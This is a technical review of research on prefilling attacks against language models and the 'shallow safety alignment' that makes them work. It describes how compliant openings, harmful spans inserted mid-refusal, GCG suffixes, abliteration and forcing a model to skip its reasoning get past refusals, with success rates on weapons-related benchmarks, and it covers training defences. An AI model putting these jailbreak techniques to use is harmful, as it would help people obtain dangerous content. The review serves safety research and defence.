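*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), is the largest study of prefilling. They tested 50 models from six providers, including versions of Llama, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The main benchmark, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 23 kinds of opening in five variants. A copy of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote most of these openings.

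Two automated judges, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, scored the answers. Their input included the request and the text the model wrote but not the prefill, so the prefill itself could not make an answer look harmful. In the main results, an attack counted as successful only if both judges rated the same answer as strongly helpful to the harmful request.

The study reports two success rates. The best-strategy rate uses the most effective kind of opening for each model and counts a request as successful if any of the five variants of that opening worked. The any-strategy rate counts a request as successful if any of the 115 prefills worked. For a fair baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

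Among six large recent models, the best-strategy rate was over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-Next, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The any-strategy rate approached 100% for every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, which reached 75%. The baseline is necessary because repeated attempts can succeed without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests at least once in 115 attempts with no prefill. Within most model families, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

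These percentages are not comparable with Qi and colleagues' 57%, which comes from one answer per request. If attempts succeeded independently with probability 0.37, at least one of five would succeed about 90% of the time. With probability 0.05, at least one of 115 would succeed 99.7% of the time. Some requests are harder than others, so the actual average rate per attempt must be somewhat higher than these figures. An any-strategy rate near 100% means that an attacker with many openings will usually find one that works, but a typical opening may succeed much less often. Across the six models, a generic agreement to help averaged 19.6%, and one that named the request averaged 47.1%, even with five variants of each.

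The appendix reports results for base and instruction-tuned Qwen3, so readers can check the shallow-alignment account in a newer model family. The table gives best-strategy rates on ClearHarm. For the tuned models, the researchers skipped the reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer.

| Success rate (%) | Base, no prefill | Base, prefill | Tuned, no prefill | Tuned, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
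| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.0 | 82.7 | 39.7 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.8 | 89.4 | 22.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.6 | 89.4 | 8.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.5 | 93.3 | 7.3 | 88.8 |

Without a prefill, tuning made a large difference to the 8B model's rate (7.3% against 42.5%). With a prefill, the tuned and untuned versions were within five percentage points. This supports Qi and colleagues' claim that an aligned model behaves much like its base model once it is past the opening. The support is weaker than the small gap suggests, because counting the best of five attempts pushes both rates towards 100% and hides differences between them.

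Prefilling also roughly doubled the 8B base model's rate, though that model had no refusal training to get around. Base models often stray from the question, and a compliant opening makes them more likely to answer it. So some of a prefill's effect has nothing to do with safety training, and shallow alignment doesn't explain all of an attack's success.

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilled models with "abliterated" ones, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. The abliterated models' success rates, between 78.2% and 98.3%, were close to the any-strategy rates for prefilling. GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It preferred the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B. For the two Qwen3-Next models it preferred the abliterated version's answer in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases, so a prefill can get a model to answer but with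 a worse answer than the model could give.

All of these figures depend on automated judges. For Qwen3 14B, prefilled at the start of its reasoning, one judge gave a best-strategy rate of 91.1% and the other 98.3%, but the rate was 55.3% when both had to accept the same answer. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) shows a wider split on a plain prefilling attack. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored the attack at 71% and StrongREJECT, another automated grader, scored it at 28%. On HarmBench, the figures were 60% and 12.5%. Struppek and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found errors, but thought them too rare to change the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most of their requests needed little reasoning.

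### Models with a reasoning stage

An attacker can prefill the start of a reasoning model's reasoning or the start of its final reply. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning. When the attack worked on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful content typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often refused in its final reply. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the harmful content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

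That is a reasonable way to count for an attacker who runs the model and can read its reasoning, but the results are more mixed as evidence about commitment. The model followed the supplied direction through one stage, then often abandoned it when a new stage opened. The refusals in *Any-Depth Alignment* also came after a marker that started a fresh turn. Commitment seems stronger within a continuous stretch of text than across a boundary that the model has learned to treat as a new beginning.

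GPT-OSS-120B resisted prefills in its reasoning much better, with an any-strategy rate of 25%. It usually identified the request as disallowed and then refused. When the researchers made it skip the reasoning, the rate rose to at least 99%, but its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 10 to 54 points from a baseline of 96.2%, depending on the opening. The reasoning stage therefore protected this model, but an attacker who controls the output can make the model skip it. Openings written to imitate a particular model's own reasoning also worked better than general ones. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, such an opening raised the rate from about 32% to 54.8%.

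### Who can still prefill

A company that hosts a closed model can decide whether to accept a partly written answer, but nobody can prevent this kind of prefilling in an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls every token in its input.

Anthropic used to offer prefilling as a feature. Its documentation, as of October 2025, recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping Claude in character during role-play. The feature was unavailable with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before replying. Qi and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that attackers could exploit the same interface.

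Anthropic removed the prefill feature with its Claude 4.6 models, and developers have run into the change on other companies' platforms. A Google developer-forum post titled *Bug* describes Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejecting requests through Google's Vertex AI after a coding tool apparently left an assistant message at the end of the conversation. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, posted by cormierjohn, reports the same result from Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks, with an error message stating that the conversation must end with a user message.

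Support for prefilling may differ between companies. Struppek and colleagues report that several providers' interfaces allow it, so a claim about whether closed models can be prefilled should include the model name and a date.

If a provider removes the prefilling feature, attackers lose the easiest way to get a compliant opening and have to raise P(opening) through the prompt, as GCG does. P(harm | opening) may be just as high as before, and outsiders lose the simplest way to measure it. Providers can also put a safety classifier in front of the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of how prefilling works inside models, recommends a classifier that reads the prompt, since text inserted into the answer can't affect it.

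### A harmful span inside a refusal

Every experiment described so far put the harmful or compliant text at the start of the answer or of a reasoning stage. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* instead cut off a refusal at a random point, added the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The resulting answer declines at first, possibly for many tokens, and then switches abruptly to instructions.

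On the 330 requests Qi and colleagues had used, this attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. The rate generally rose with the length of the inserted span, but ten tokens could already redirect the answer. In a separate run, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat some further ordinary safety training and compared the two positions:

| Success rate (%) | 25 harmful tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
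|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted within a refusal | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Prefilled at the start | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |

The refusal in front of the harmful span gave essentially no protection.

"Success" has a looser meaning here than in Qi and colleagues' work. The researchers let the model write 50 more tokens and counted a success if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in them. Rambling would pass this test, and so would an answer that became a refusal after the fiftieth token. Qi and colleagues' stricter judge rated 56% to 57% of answers harmful with 20 to 40 prefilled tokens, compared with a 75.3% success rate here with 25. The extra training makes the models slightly different, but the gap suggests that perhaps a quarter of these successes would not count as seriously harmful, which would still leave a majority.

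The insertion experiment suggests that the opening decides the response only as long as no later text contradicts it. A refusal makes more refusal likely, but when the latest text points towards a harmful answer, the model tends to follow that text. This is a problem for the idea that only the first tokens matter. Qi and colleagues' earlier finding seemed to support that idea, because a few words of refusal at the start made a base model look nearly as safe as its aligned version.

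This result is consistent with the KL measurements. If training changed mainly the first few tokens, a model should have little defence in the middle of an answer, and the experiment found this. The result also suggests that protecting the opening would not be enough, although the KL measurements alone might imply that it would. The paper therefore trains a model to recover from harmful spans at any position, and it offers a theorem on why ordinary training concentrates on the early tokens.

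### States that no prompt may reach

Prefilling can put a model into a state it would almost never enter by itself. Suppose that, even under the best prompt an attacker can find, each of the five tokens in some harmful opening has a probability of 0.02 given the ones before it. The whole opening then has a probability of about 3 in a billion, and prefilling raises this to one. The measured P(harm | opening) is accurate, but a user who can only send prompts would almost never get the opening it depends on. The insertion experiment is an extreme case, since models rarely break off a refusal mid-sentence to start giving instructions.

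How serious this is depends on the attacker. Someone running an open-weight model can type in the opening directly, so the measured rate is the real risk. For a hosted model that doesn't allow prefilling, the rate matters only for openings that a prompt can produce, and that prompt may also change how the model continues.

The model may also respond to the strangeness of the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models trained further after pretraining recognise and react to their own generations. In one experiment, researchers told a Llama model that there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its answer, and asked it to judge whether they had. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models on a similar question. After the same prompt, a model's computation is identical whether it wrote the tokens or someone else inserted them, so it can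 only recognise inserted text by its difference from what the model would normally write. An opening copied from GPT-3.5 could therefore make Llama more wary than one Llama had produced under a successful attack, and prefilling would then underestimate the danger of the openings that prompts can actually produce.

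## Theory: why training might act mostly on the first tokens

A model that almost never starts a harmful answer on its own gets almost no training in stopping one. Qi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for shallow alignment, with an informal argument about each stage of safety training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. People who refuse a request do so from the first word. They wouldn't naturally write half a set of dangerous instructions and then decline, so the training data contain no examples of this.

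Reinforcement learning could fill this gap, because the reward model scores whatever the language model writes, including harmful answers. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal writes very few harmful answers. Out of 10,000 answers to harmful requests, training can learn what should follow a compliant opening from 5,000 if half of them open that way, but from only ten if 0.1% do. The model can therefore change only its opening with hardly any penalty.

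The argument assumes that the model rarely complies by the time reinforcement learning begins. A model that still complies often will receive many penalties before it learns to open with refusals, and those penalties could change its later tokens too. The argument also doesn't fit direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model and trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the rejected answer is a complete set of harmful instructions, the training data include harmful text at every position, so shallow alignment after DPO needs another explanation.

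### Small gradients where the next token is predictable

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proposes an explanation that covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its premise is that the base model can already predict the later tokens of an answer, so training on them changes little.

The formal version of this premise is autoregressive consistency. A base model has the property on a set of answers if, for each answer y to a request x and any ε above zero, there is a position t_c such that for every later position t

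P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε

The theory assumes that, in both refusals and harmful answers, the model eventually becomes almost certain of every next token. Any finite answer meets the definition trivially if t_c lies past its last token, so the assumption is meaningful only when t_c is small compared with the answer's length.

The next step concerns how a model produces probabilities. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax Jacobian is a table, A, of how much each probability changes when each logit changes slightly. If one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits hardly move anything. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries. Then

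‖A‖² ≤ 1 − P(next token)² < 2ε

Training can change the probabilities only through the logits. If the logits' sensitivity to the model's weights is at most a constant C, the sensitivity of the probabilities at late positions is below C√(2ε).

The usual training loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is (P − 1, 1 − P), which has length √2 × (1 − P). The length is 0.71 when P is 0.5 and 0.014, fifty times smaller, when P is 0.99.

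In supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the loss is the sum of these terms over the refusal's tokens. A base model finds the opening words of a refusal unlikely and the rest of it easy to predict, so the opening produces the largest gradients. The DPO loss compares a refusal r with a harmful answer h:

L = −log σ(β × k), where k = log [P(r | x) / P_base(r | x)] − log [P(h | x) / P_base(h | x)]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The loss falls as the model makes the refusal more likely, or the harmful answer less likely, than the base model did. Its gradient also splits into one term per token, so the same bound applies at each token of both answers.

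DPO can also lead to shallow alignment in a second way, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Every token's gradient is multiplied by the same factor, σ(−βk), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as k grows, no matter which tokens increased k. Suppose training raises the first refusal token's probability from 0.10 to 0.96, lowers the first harmful token's from 0.5 to 0.001, and changes nothing else. With β = 1, the factor drops to about 0.0002, and training puts almost no further pressure on the later harmful tokens. With β = 0.1, it drops only to 0.30, so the effect depends heavily on β.

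The theorem itself extends the small-gradient result from the first training step to a run of K steps. Each step may make the late tokens slightly less certain, so ε grows a little each time. The proof shows that late predictions still end within a chosen distance ε₂ of the base model's, provided the learning rate η satisfies

η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG)

where G is an upper limit on the gradient during the run, and α reflects how sharply the late predictions respond to the weights.

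Each step moves the weights by at most ηG, so this condition limits how far they can move in total. The late predictions stay close to the base model's partly because the weights are assumed to. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds in changing the first tokens.

The bound is also limited because it applies to each token separately, and a refusal has many late tokens. Suppose a refusal has 325 tokens, like the one from Llama-2-7B-Chat described earlier, and the base model gives each of the first five a probability of 0.1 and each of the other 320 a probability of 0.99. In the two-token simplification, the sum of the first five gradients has a length of at most 6.4, and the sum of the other 320 has a length of at most 4.5. The late total would be much smaller if the late gradients pointed in different directions. They probably do, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

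### Measured probabilities near one half

The researchers checked their premise on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each came with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, while the theorem requires values close to 1.

They call this a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption and say it does not literally verify the assumption. They add that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would serve equally well. They are right about language, but the bound is still uninformative. With ε = 0.5 it becomes ‖A‖² < 1, which is true of every probability distribution, including the one at the first token.

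In the two-token case, the gradient's length is proportional to 1 − P, so an average probability of 0.5 gives an average length of 0.71, even if some tokens are almost certain and others much less so. A first token with probability 0.1 gives 1.27. The measured probabilities therefore support gradients that shrink by a factor of about two after the opening, and the fiftyfold drop in the idealised example seems implausible. Autoregressive consistency probably contributes to shallow alignment, but the theorem doesn't show that its effect is large enough to be the main cause.

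### Tokens that settle whether an answer is harmful

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses reinforcement learning and starts from harm instead of predictability. The training objective is to minimise

λ × (expected harm) + KL(model ‖ base model)

where harm is a score between 0 and 1 for the finished answer and λ sets its importance. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Each new token moves this expectation up or down, and the average squared size of the move at position t is the "harm information" Iₜ. Added over all positions, the Iₜ equal the total variance of harm.

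Young proves that the gradient of expected harm at position t is the average covariance between hₜ and the gradient of log P(yₜ | earlier tokens). If every candidate for token t leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training gets no signal at that position. The gradient is exactly zero past what Young calls the harm horizon, the point after which the harm score can no longer change, so Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. Before the horizon, the gradient's length is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information Iₜ. With small λ and separate parameters for each position, the KL divergence at a position is at most proportional to Iₜ. This bound would reproduce the measured curves if harm information is concentrated early.

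The exact result needs a sharp horizon. Suppose a model opens compliantly with probability q and otherwise refuses. After a compliant opening, one later token decides whether the model turns back, with probability r, or completes a harmful answer. The harm information is then

- at the opening: q(1 − q)(1 − r)²
- at the later token: q × r(1 − r)

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the harm information is 0.2025 at the opening and 0.045 at the later token. Taking square roots, the limit on the later token's gradient is 47% of the limit on the opening's, which is not a sharp drop. With r = 0.01 it is 14%. The horizon is sharp only for a model that nearly always goes through with what it has started, so autoregressive commitment is a premise of Young's theorem. In line with Qi and colleagues' sampling argument, if training then lowers q from 0.5 to 0.01 while r stays at 0.1, the harm information at the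 later token falls from 0.045 to 0.0009.

The prefilling results suggest that real horizons have no sharp cutoff. Even when Llama-2-7B-Chat was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the GPT-4 judge did not count 43% of the model's answers as harmful.

Young's gradients are also averages over every answer the model might write, whereas real training uses a limited sample. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), when a single reward arrives at the end of an answer and the running estimate of that reward is poor, most tokens in the answer receive an update of the same sign. A late token can get a sizeable push in any one update, even if the pushes would cancel on average. The poor estimate is assumed here, not measured, but the argument suggests that "zero gradient" describes the average over many updates better than any single update.

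### Position, preference data and depth

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to token position. They argue that a late token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient, while an early token influences all later predictions and so receives corrections from many terms of the loss. On this view, safety training stops before it reaches the later positions.

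They offer reasons for these mechanisms but no proof, and I doubt that either works as described.

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every position through the same number of layers and connects each position directly to all earlier ones, so the path from a late token's loss back to the weights isn't obviously longer than an early token's. All positions also share the same weights. The reasoning would apply equally to pretraining, which means models should learn later tokens poorly there, but base models predict later tokens better than early ones.

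Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position, but in the main text they report KL curves and counts of "base-favored tokens", vocabulary items to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests with compliant openings, they counted about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 on ordinary requests. They attribute the higher early count to conflict between the two models and the lower late count to insufficient training, so it is hard to see which pattern would have contradicted their explanation. They also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 instruction-tuned one, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

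Their intervention is more persuasive. Lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favours while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. The base model's remaining influence therefore matters for safety, but the experiment can't show why training didn't remove it.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, cut the answers in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on the shortened versions. They found that the signal separating preferred from rejected answers often lies in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data could learn to score an answer by its opening, and Young acknowledges that a reward model may have a harm horizon of its own. The horizon would then come partly from the reward model and not only from the answers.

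Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how much training a model needs to refuse reliably at a chosen depth in its response. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Here the state is the recent text. Each training step raises the probability of staying in a refusal state, and each increase is γ times the previous one. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, their formula requires 65 steps.

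This can't explain shallow alignment, because it assumes that training applies pressure at the chosen depth. Kao and colleagues also assume that a language model never moves on to harmful content once its text includes a refusal. The insertion experiment contradicts that, since a harmful span redirected a refusal. Their tests on real language models used three small ones.

Young gives a more practical definition of depth, based on a fixed distribution of harmful openings and a set of recovery tokens, such as those that begin an apology. A model is recoverable to depth T at level ε if the recovery tokens have a total probability of at least ε at every position up to T. Young shows that penalising a model for failing to recover, with strength β at a given position, raises the log-odds of recovery there by exactly β. If the base model recovers with probability 0.001, β = 5 raises this to about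 0.13. The result assumes that training can set the probabilities at each position freely. The definition also counts a token such as "I" as recovery, though it could also continue a harmful answer.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

According to all four explanations, ordinary safety training provides little signal about what to do deep inside a harmful answer. They differ on why, so different evidence would count against each one.

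| Account | Why later tokens change little | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Training rarely includes harmful openings | Alignment stays shallow when training often starts from harmful openings |
| *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* | The base model already predicts them | Late tokens that surprise the base model still produce small gradients |
| Young | Earlier tokens have settled the harm | Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches recovery after the harm horizon |
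| Bach and colleagues | Gradients weaken with position | Training changes a late safety decision as strongly as an early one |

*ShallowDefend* provides evidence on the last row. In its model, the KL divergence peaked near the decision that precedes the reply, and overwriting that decision could make the reply safer or less safe. Training therefore acted most strongly near the point that determined the answer, even though that point came after the first tokens. This favours Young's explanation over a pure position effect. These results don't count against autoregressive consistency, because the reply may also be easy to predict once the decision is made.

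Those two theories make different predictions about an unusual but harmless phrase late in a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning should teach the phrase because the base model assigns it a low probability, while reinforcement learning on harm alone should not, because the phrase doesn't affect the harm score. Both predictions could be correct, since the theories cover different training methods.

Longer training is another way to test the two accounts. On Young's account, more of the same training cannot deepen alignment, while on the incomplete-learning account it might do so slowly. The insertion study ran a small version of this test, training Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes over 256 harmful requests with ordinary refusals, mixed with harmless examples. About three-quarters of prefilling attacks that supplied 25 tokens still succeeded. That fits Young's account slightly better, though 256 requests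 may be too few to show a slow effect.

Young's most distinctive prediction is that an aligned model will differ from its base model at late positions without being any more likely to recover from harmful text. The KL result above treats each position as having its own parameters, but a real model shares weights across positions, so a change aimed at the first token also alters later predictions. The proof shows only that these late changes are unrelated to harm once the harm is settled, so they could still help or hurt after an unfamiliar prefilled opening. If Young is right, the high late divergence in *SAVeR$^2$* would not by itself be evidence of deep alignment.

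Published results address the two halves of this prediction in different models. Bach and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and about 0.5 later on, which is still clearly above zero. Struppek and colleagues found that tuned and base versions of Qwen3 8B were almost equally vulnerable to prefilling. A direct test would give one base model and its aligned version the same harmful openings, then record the KL divergence and the probability of turning back at each position.

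## Training experiments: extending safety to later tokens

If aligned models are easy to attack because safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, then training that also affects later tokens should make them harder to attack. Several groups have trained models to test this prediction. Their experiments change the model, so they can be stronger evidence about causes than a KL curve, which only shows where an aligned model and its base model differ. But a defence can work for reasons other than the intended one, so the controls matter as much as the main results.

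### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built a kind of training example that ordinary safety data lacks, which they call a safety recovery example. Each one contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a complete refusal. In a typical example, the answer begins the first step of some dangerous instructions and then abruptly switches to "I cannot fulfill your request," so the text is barely coherent.

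Write x for the harmful request, h for the harmful answer and r for the refusal. Training minimises

0.2 × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(y | z)]

where z is a harmless instruction and y is the original model's own answer to it. The first term teaches the model to refuse after a harmful start, and the second keeps its ordinary answers as they were. In half of the safety examples k is zero, which makes them plain refusals. In the other half k is a random number from 1 to 100.

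Almost all of the loss in the first term comes from the second half, where the refusal follows harmful tokens. For example, the model might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.96 right after the request, for a loss of 0.04, but only 0.001 after twenty harmful tokens, for a loss of 6.9.

Qi and colleagues didn't have the data and pipeline behind Llama 2's safety training, so they couldn't repeat it with recovery examples. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests that didn't overlap with their test sets. A jailbroken copy of the same model wrote the harmful answers to these requests.

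| Attack success (%) | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' earlier tests, and the prefilling attacks use it too. MaliciousInstruct comes from the original study of the sampling attack.

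The success rate of prefilling, the attack most similar to the training data, fell by more than 90%. The test openings came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and the training openings from a jailbroken Llama, so the model hadn't just memorised one source's style. But both sets came from harmful answers, and other kinds of openings are a harder test. The model recovered almost as reliably after 40 tokens as after five, which is mild evidence against Bach and colleagues' view that training signals weaken at later token positions.

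The sampling attack is more informative because nothing in the training data resembled it. The attacker keeps the request unchanged, samples many answers under different randomness settings and picks the most harmful one. By chance, some answers begin without a refusal, and a shallowly aligned model then continues with a harmful answer. Recovery training would help in those cases. The plain refusals in the training mix may also have made such openings less common, and the success rates don't separate the two effects.

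### Why GCG still works

GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, even though the KL divergence from the base model had risen sharply at later positions. Qi and colleagues ran the suffix search against the trained model itself, ten times for each model, and reported the mean of the three most successful runs. That mean is a reasonable estimate of a persistent attacker's success rate.

GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI also fell much less than the prefilling results would predict, from 36.5% to 18.4%. It would have fallen to between 2% and 3% if suffixes had produced compliant openings as often as before and recovery training had cut the rate of harmful answers after those openings by the same factor as in the prefilling test. This estimate is rough because the two attacks used different system prompts, but a gap this large probably has other causes.

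One possible cause is that the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can weaken the recovery as well as the first refusal. Another is that GCG aims for an agreement to help, while the recovery examples broke off after the start of a harmful answer. A model could learn to stop after dangerous text and still be slow to stop after "Sure, here is". Either way, the prefilling rate for one set of openings is a poor estimate of the conditional harm rate under an optimised suffix.

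### Harmful text in the middle of an answer

Qi and colleagues compared their trained model with the original, so some of the improvement could have come from any further safety training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* provides a better control by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, each using Qi and colleagues' safety data and a set of harmless instructions. In the first, the safety examples contained only ordinary refusals. In the second, the refusals followed the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, a simplified form of the recovery examples. In the third, the same 50 tokens were inserted partway through a refusal, at the point where the model was most likely to continue them.

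To find that point, the researchers cut each refusal at 32 random positions, inserted the harmful tokens and gave each position a score:

score = average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation − average log-probability per token of the likeliest new refusal

At each position in a harmful response, the score compares the per-token probability of the harmful continuation with that of the most likely refusal from a list of four short ones. If the harmful continuation has a probability of 0.5 per token and the refusal 0.05, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or 2.3. If the refusal has a probability of 0.3 instead, the score is 0.5. Training uses the highest-scoring position and teaches the model to produce the refusal from there. The procedure borrows from adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for the input that a model currently handles worst and train on it.

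| Attack success (%) | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Refusals after prefilled openings | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Refusals after worst insertions | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Examples in which the model has to turn back from harmful text made the difference. The first row shows that not just any additional safety training would have worked. This result fits every account in the previous section that blames a lack of training signal after harmful text, so it doesn't help choose among them.

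Training on prefilled openings helped against insertions, but 18.4% to 34.3% of them still succeeded, depending on the length of the harmful span. Training on the worst insertion point reduced this to between 2.7% and 5.9% but did not improve the defence against prefilling. The pattern held on two other models. On Gemma-2-9b-it, insertion training was clearly weaker against prefilling, where 13.8% to 29.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% after prefill training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, insertion training was at least as good as prefill training against prefills of 50 tokens or more.

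Each kind of training therefore protected best against the situation it covered, possibly because an inserted harmful span contradicts the refusal before it, and the model can learn to notice the contradiction. A prefilled answer contains no such contradiction. Protection also weakened as the harmful opening got longer. The model trained on 50-token openings failed 3.8% of the time after 25 tokens and 20.9% of the time after 100. If training had taught a general rule against continuing harmful text, the failure rate should have risen less.

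These percentages can't be compared with Qi and colleagues'. The baseline here is a model with extra training on ordinary refusals, while theirs was the untouched chat model. The success test here, a search for refusal phrases, is looser than their GPT-4 judge. The second training scheme also differs from theirs because it always uses 50 harmful tokens and weights the safety examples more heavily. The rows can be compared with each other, but the gap between 2.8% in one paper and 3.8% in the other doesn't show that the original recipe was better.

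The researchers also tested attacks outside the training set-up on 200 HarmBench requests. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% on the untouched model to 2.5% after insertion training. The success rates of two attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. The insertion examples may explain these gains, but there is no result for the version trained on prefilled openings, so the test can't show how much of the improvement any recovery training would have brought.

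### A second group's results

Bach and colleagues ran recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat as a baseline for their own method. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of GCG attacks fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. This is useful confirmation that recovery training works on this model, because they had no obvious reason to favor a competing method.

Before training, GCG's success rate averaged 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points. Since success rates can only lie between 0 and 100%, some searches must have worked nearly every time and others hardly at all. A mean over all searches doesn't show how well the best ones do. Qi and colleagues' 19.0% comes from their best three runs in ten, so different ways of averaging could account for much of the gap between 19.0% and 1.6%.

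Bach and colleagues' own method doesn't use recovery examples. It penalises the raw scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly relative to the aligned model, in contexts where an answer has begun harmfully. It also trains the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model, whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. Their results vary a lot between models:

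| Prefilling success (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 |

Most of the evidence for deeper training comes from Llama 2, the easiest case in the table. Before this training, prefilling attacks succeeded much more often on the newer models, and one of them still gave a harmful answer more than 40% of the time afterward.

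In a further experiment, Bach and colleagues damaged the safety of three models by fine-tuning them on harmless instructions, then applied their method as a repair. Harmful answers to plain requests fell to 1.0% or less. A prefilling attack on a repaired model still succeeded 44.5% of the time, about the same as the 47.4% for the undamaged model. The repair had restored the original, shallow level of protection, but a developer who checked only plain requests would not have seen that it was shallow.

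### Protecting the first five tokens

Deeper training tests whether models are vulnerable because they lack safety at later tokens. The other part of the explanation is that their existing safety depends on the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues tested this part by fine-tuning models on harmful data with a loss that resists changes to those tokens. If refusals depend on these tokens, protecting them should preserve the refusals.

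For each token y at position t, let R be the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the original aligned model. The loss is

L = −sum over t of (2 / βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log Rₜ)

where σ is the logistic function and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at that position. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ)

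At the start R is 1 and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As the model gives a token more probability than the aligned model did, the weight shrinks and the token has less effect on training. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as likely as it was under the aligned model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 at later positions.

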